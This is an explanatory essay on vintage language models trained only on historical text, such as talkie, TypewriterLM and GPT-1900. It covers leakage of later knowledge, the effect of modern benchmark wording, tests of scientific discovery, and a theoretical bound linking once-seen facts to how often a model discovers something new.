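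A model trained only to predict human text is easier to interpret because everything it can do comes from that training. Researchers can get close to this case with a vintage language model, which they train only on text from before a chosen date. If the date is early enough, the text can't include chatbot output or questions from modern tests. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking a current model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, so prompting is no substitute for training a vintage model.

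### talkie, a model of text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they knew of, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because US copyright had expired on works from before then.

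They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The twin did better on standard tests on average, but the gap shrank by roughly half when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic, and talkie was further behind on knowledge. So most of the language skill these tests measure doesn't seem to depend on the web or anything else written in the last 90 years.

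Another experiment measured talkie's surprisal, or how poorly it predicted text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". Average surprisal, in bits per byte of text, rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia, with a modern model, Llama 3.1, as a control. The vintage models' surprisal rose around their cutoff dates while Llama's stayed nearly flat, so the rise isn't just because recent events are harder to describe.

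Levine and colleagues see this as an early step towards measuring how well a model can forecast. It is a small step, because much of the surprise may come from new names and words. A better test would check whether the model gives descriptions of real events a higher probability than equally well-written descriptions of events that never happened.

One experiment tested whether vintage models could write Python, a programming language from 1991. The researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and gave each model 100 tries at every problem in the HumanEval coding test. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code, but they improved slowly with scale. Their correct programs were all either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

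One problem gave talkie a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which is correct. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but the line it changed contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied the line and changed one sign at random would be right a third of the time, and almost certainly at least once in 100 tries. The success rate on a single try would be better evidence.

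Even so, talkie wrote a few Python programs, which no one in 1930 could have done. This is consistent with the human-ceiling claim, since many people in 1930 could have learned to make such small changes from the same examples. But it shows that prediction taught the model something more general than the subjects in its training text.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level successor to talkie in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind, which suggests that the successor had not come out.

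### How modern knowledge gets in

An early 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers had filtered the training text with a program that detects anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

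Text written after a model's cutoff date can enter its training data when an old book includes a later editor's introduction or a library catalogue gives the wrong date. Luo and colleagues found a less obvious cause in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, but whose training data included material on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue sometimes dated volumes of journals and other series by the year the series began, so recent volumes of old series passed the filter. Better scanning software can add to the problem. Levine and colleagues found that modern systems, which use language models to read the page, sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription.

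Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about events before and after their cutoffs to estimate how much had leaked, and had a modern model grade the answers. A strict grading rule required the right year and some further information, while a looser rule required only the further information.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, looser | Events after the cutoff, looser |
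|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version on the strict rule | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Leaks are rare by this measure, but the measure probably understates them. Most of these models can recall only a small share of the events they were supposed to learn about, so they could have read about later events without being able to recall them. Leaked ideas and values would be even harder to detect. Outside researchers can't search talkie's corpus for leaks unless its developers release it, and in May 2026 talkie's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed no public datasets.

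The chat versions of talkie are less purely products of human text than the base models. Levine and colleagues avoided ordinary chatbot data and began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and trained talkie to write answers that Claude preferred, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and another version of Claude. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably shapes talkie's behaviour.

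Luo and colleagues used a stricter method to fine-tune TypewriterLM. Each answer in the training data could use only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the". On a set of everyday requests, judges preferred the answers of one resulting chat version to GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time, so the restriction did little harm to the answers. Modern models still wrote some of the questions and selected the examples.

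These problems make the base model the better evidence, although it is awkward to test. The base version of talkie recalled 2.9% of past events and the chat version 34.5%. Chat training is very unlikely to have taught the model that many events, so most of the difference probably comes from learning to answer questions. Giving the base model some solved examples in old-fashioned prose would be a fairer test of what it learned from prediction.

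### Small models, bad scans and modern tests

A vintage model's failures are much harder to interpret than its successes, because a skill that talkie lacks may just need a larger model. GPT-3 had about 13 times as many parameters as talkie and saw slightly more text, so its training took roughly 16 times as much computation.

Poor transcription also slows learning. Nobody published digital text in 1930, so every page in talkie's corpus came from a scan. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software inserted stray symbols throughout the text, turning "emerald green" into "e^merald ^reen". Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The researchers suspect that transcription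 errors, along with differences in what people wrote about, explain part of the gap between talkie and its twin.

The wording of modern tests adds to the problem. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene. They first removed questions that needed knowledge from after 1800. They then had a modern model rewrite many of the rest in old-fashioned prose, turning "baking cookies", for example, into baking biscuits at the hearth.

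| Model | Parameters | Latest text | Original | Timeless topics | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern topics changed little, but the old-fashioned wording lowered the modern models' scores by 7 to 12 points and raised those of the two older vintage models by about 4. A change in difficulty alone would have moved all the scores in the same direction. Qwen3-4B's 16-point lead over talkie on the original questions almost disappeared on the rewritten ones, so much of that lead came from familiarity with modern prose.

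Talkie does not match modern models on everything from its own period. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. The newest GPT models did better, although they were trained on text from every period. A model trained on a century of writing learns from text of both the 1840s and the 1920s, but nothing requires it to keep the two styles separate when someone asks for one.

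### Could a model have discovered relativity?

A much harder test, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915.

If a model trained only on human text from before general relativity derived the theory, that result would refute the idea that a predictor can only repeat or rearrange conclusions people had already reached. It would not strictly refute the claim that a model cannot surpass the people who wrote its training text, because Einstein's early papers would be in that text and he later found the theory himself. By 1911, he had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The model would have to combine these ideas and add what was missing, which requires far more than answering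 the two-step questions on which language models have struggled.

The test would also need much cleaner data than any vintage model has had so far. Einstein published his full account of the theory in 1916 in *Annalen der Physik*, a journal founded more than a century earlier. If a catalogue dated that volume by the year the journal began, the training text would include the answer.

Michael Hla attempted something similar on a small scale in his project Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text written before 1900. He then gave it the evidence that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, to see whether it could reach the same conclusions.

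The meaning of a good answer depends on which version of GPT-1900 gave it. The base model learned only from old text. According to Luo and colleagues, the chat version also trained on answers written freely by modern language models, which had learned later physics. Even answers that don't mention photons could teach GPT-1900 which kinds of explanation to favour. Rewards from a modern judge would have the same weakness. If a model suggests that light comes in packets only after such training, the idea can't be credited to nineteenth-century text.

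The base model is pure enough but seems too weak. It scored 23.9% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing gives about 25%. The test's modern wording may have lowered the score, but a model at that level is still unlikely to work out why classical physics fails. If it did write a sentence resembling quantum theory, chance would be a reasonable explanation, especially after many attempts.

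The prompt can also reveal part of the answer, because its writer knows which of the many unexplained measurements in 1900 would overturn the existing theory, and physicists at the time didn't. Similarly, a judge who knows the answer may read it into a vague remark about energy and light. Researchers could check for both problems by including prompts without the crucial measurements and having the judge grade all the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. If the model proposes quanta just as often without those measurements, it isn't reasoning from them.

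### A limit on how often a model discovers something

Uzunoglu and colleagues take a more general approach to discovery. They call a fact that appears in only one training document a "monofact", and they start from μ, the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents.

This share indicates how much the data has left out. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 50/1,000, or 5%, by the Good–Turing estimate. Likewise, if 30% of the training examples contain a fact that occurs only once, about 30% of further true text would contain facts the model has not seen.

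Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala earlier used this to explain why language models make things up. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in reality, but it can't separate the true ones from the false ones. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly everything new it produces is false. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which makes discovery nearly impossible.

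Uzunoglu and colleagues replace that assumption. They suppose that the training data makes some unseen statements plausible, as known materials make some new chemical formulas more plausible than others. Each statement in this "frontier" has a probability between α and β of being true. All other unseen statements are almost certainly false. Leaving out terms that become negligible with enough data and enough false statements, they prove that the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries satisfies

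α (1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ discoveries ≤ β (μ + c)

Here c is the model's calibration error, and ρ is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For example, let μ be 0.3, c 0.05, ρ 0.6, α 0.1 and β 0.5. Discoveries then make up at least 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 1%, of the output, and at most 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%. With these values of α and β, the model must also produce between one and nine false frontier statements for every discovery.

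The proof assumes that each document contains exactly one statement, that everything in the training data is true, and that calibration never averages frontier statements together with facts the model has seen. Ordinary text meets none of these conditions exactly, and the researchers say that α and β are hard to estimate in practice. Still, the formula has no term for how clever the writers were. A calibrated predictor can produce true statements that no one has written, and the limit on how often it does so depends on how much the text leaves out.

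The bound counts every discovery equally, whether a new alloy or a new theory of gravity, so it can't be used to answer Hassabis's question. It is also tightest for models with small calibration errors, and training on rewards can make a model's probabilities less accurate. In the example, once c reaches 0.7, the upper limit is β regardless of the number of monofacts.

The researchers tested the connection between monofacts and discovery in two experiments. In the first, a model received a set of chemical elements, target properties and a description of a crystal's structure that did not reveal its composition, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the second, the model had to find the single edit to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would produce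 a given level of activity in three types of human cell. For this test, the researchers held out examples at random instead of by date.

They fine-tuned two models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100%. For materials, a monofact was a combination of elements that appeared only once. For DNA, it was a sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other. In both experiments, models trained on more monofacts got more test answers exactly right, whether they had one try or sixteen. More time for reasoning raised the scores but did not remove the trend.

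How often each combination of elements appears matters as well as variety. In one comparison, every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations. At one extreme, each combination appeared twice. At the other, 4,000 appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. The models trained on the second set found more new materials. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration became worse at high monofact rates and the trend disappeared, as they expected from the theory.

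The experiments support the idea that, in fine-tuning, many different cases seen once can be more useful than fewer cases seen repeatedly. They support the theorem less strongly, because it counts individual statements and describes what a model generates without a prompt, while the experiments counted combinations of elements or similar DNA sequences and gave models specific problems.

They are also weak evidence about pure predictors. Both models had training beyond pretraining before the experiments began, and in the second stage they learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. That model came out in July 2026, after the test materials had entered the database, so its reasoning might have carried some knowledge of them. But the same trend appeared before this stage, when the experiments had trained the models only on formulas, so Claude's reasoning can't fully explain it.

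A vintage model would suit a more direct test. Researchers could estimate how many facts occur only once in its corpus, collect the model's unsupported claims, and check those claims against what people have learned since.

### Whether the pure case tells us about deployed models

Leading laboratories do not deploy pure predictors, so studying them is a poor way to forecast how well the systems people use will perform. Current models were trained on far more text than talkie, and training with rewards can make a skill reliable even if the model barely learned it from prediction. A low score from talkie therefore doesn't predict a low score from a current model.

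But researchers also want to know why deployed models can do what they do, which requires a model to compare them with. The Qwen base models used in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability may have learned part of their skill from chatbots' solutions. This explanation would largely disappear with a vintage base model such as talkie. Researchers could reward talkie for correct answers to arithmetic problems, checked by a program, and compare the trained model with the original over many tries. If the trained model started to write out long calculations and check them, it would have learned to do so from old text or from the rewards, not from another model's reasoning.

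This would work only if talkie solved some problems to begin with, and it may be too small for that. A cutoff of 1930 is also stricter than the question requires. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models of Polish text from before 1918, lists several projects with later cutoffs. One of them, ChronoGPT, has a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The versions for years before 2022 would have been trained on little or no chatbot text, and their developers could draw on digital writing instead of scans. But a later cutoff leaves fewer discoveries to test the model on and makes it more likely that the training text included the test questions.
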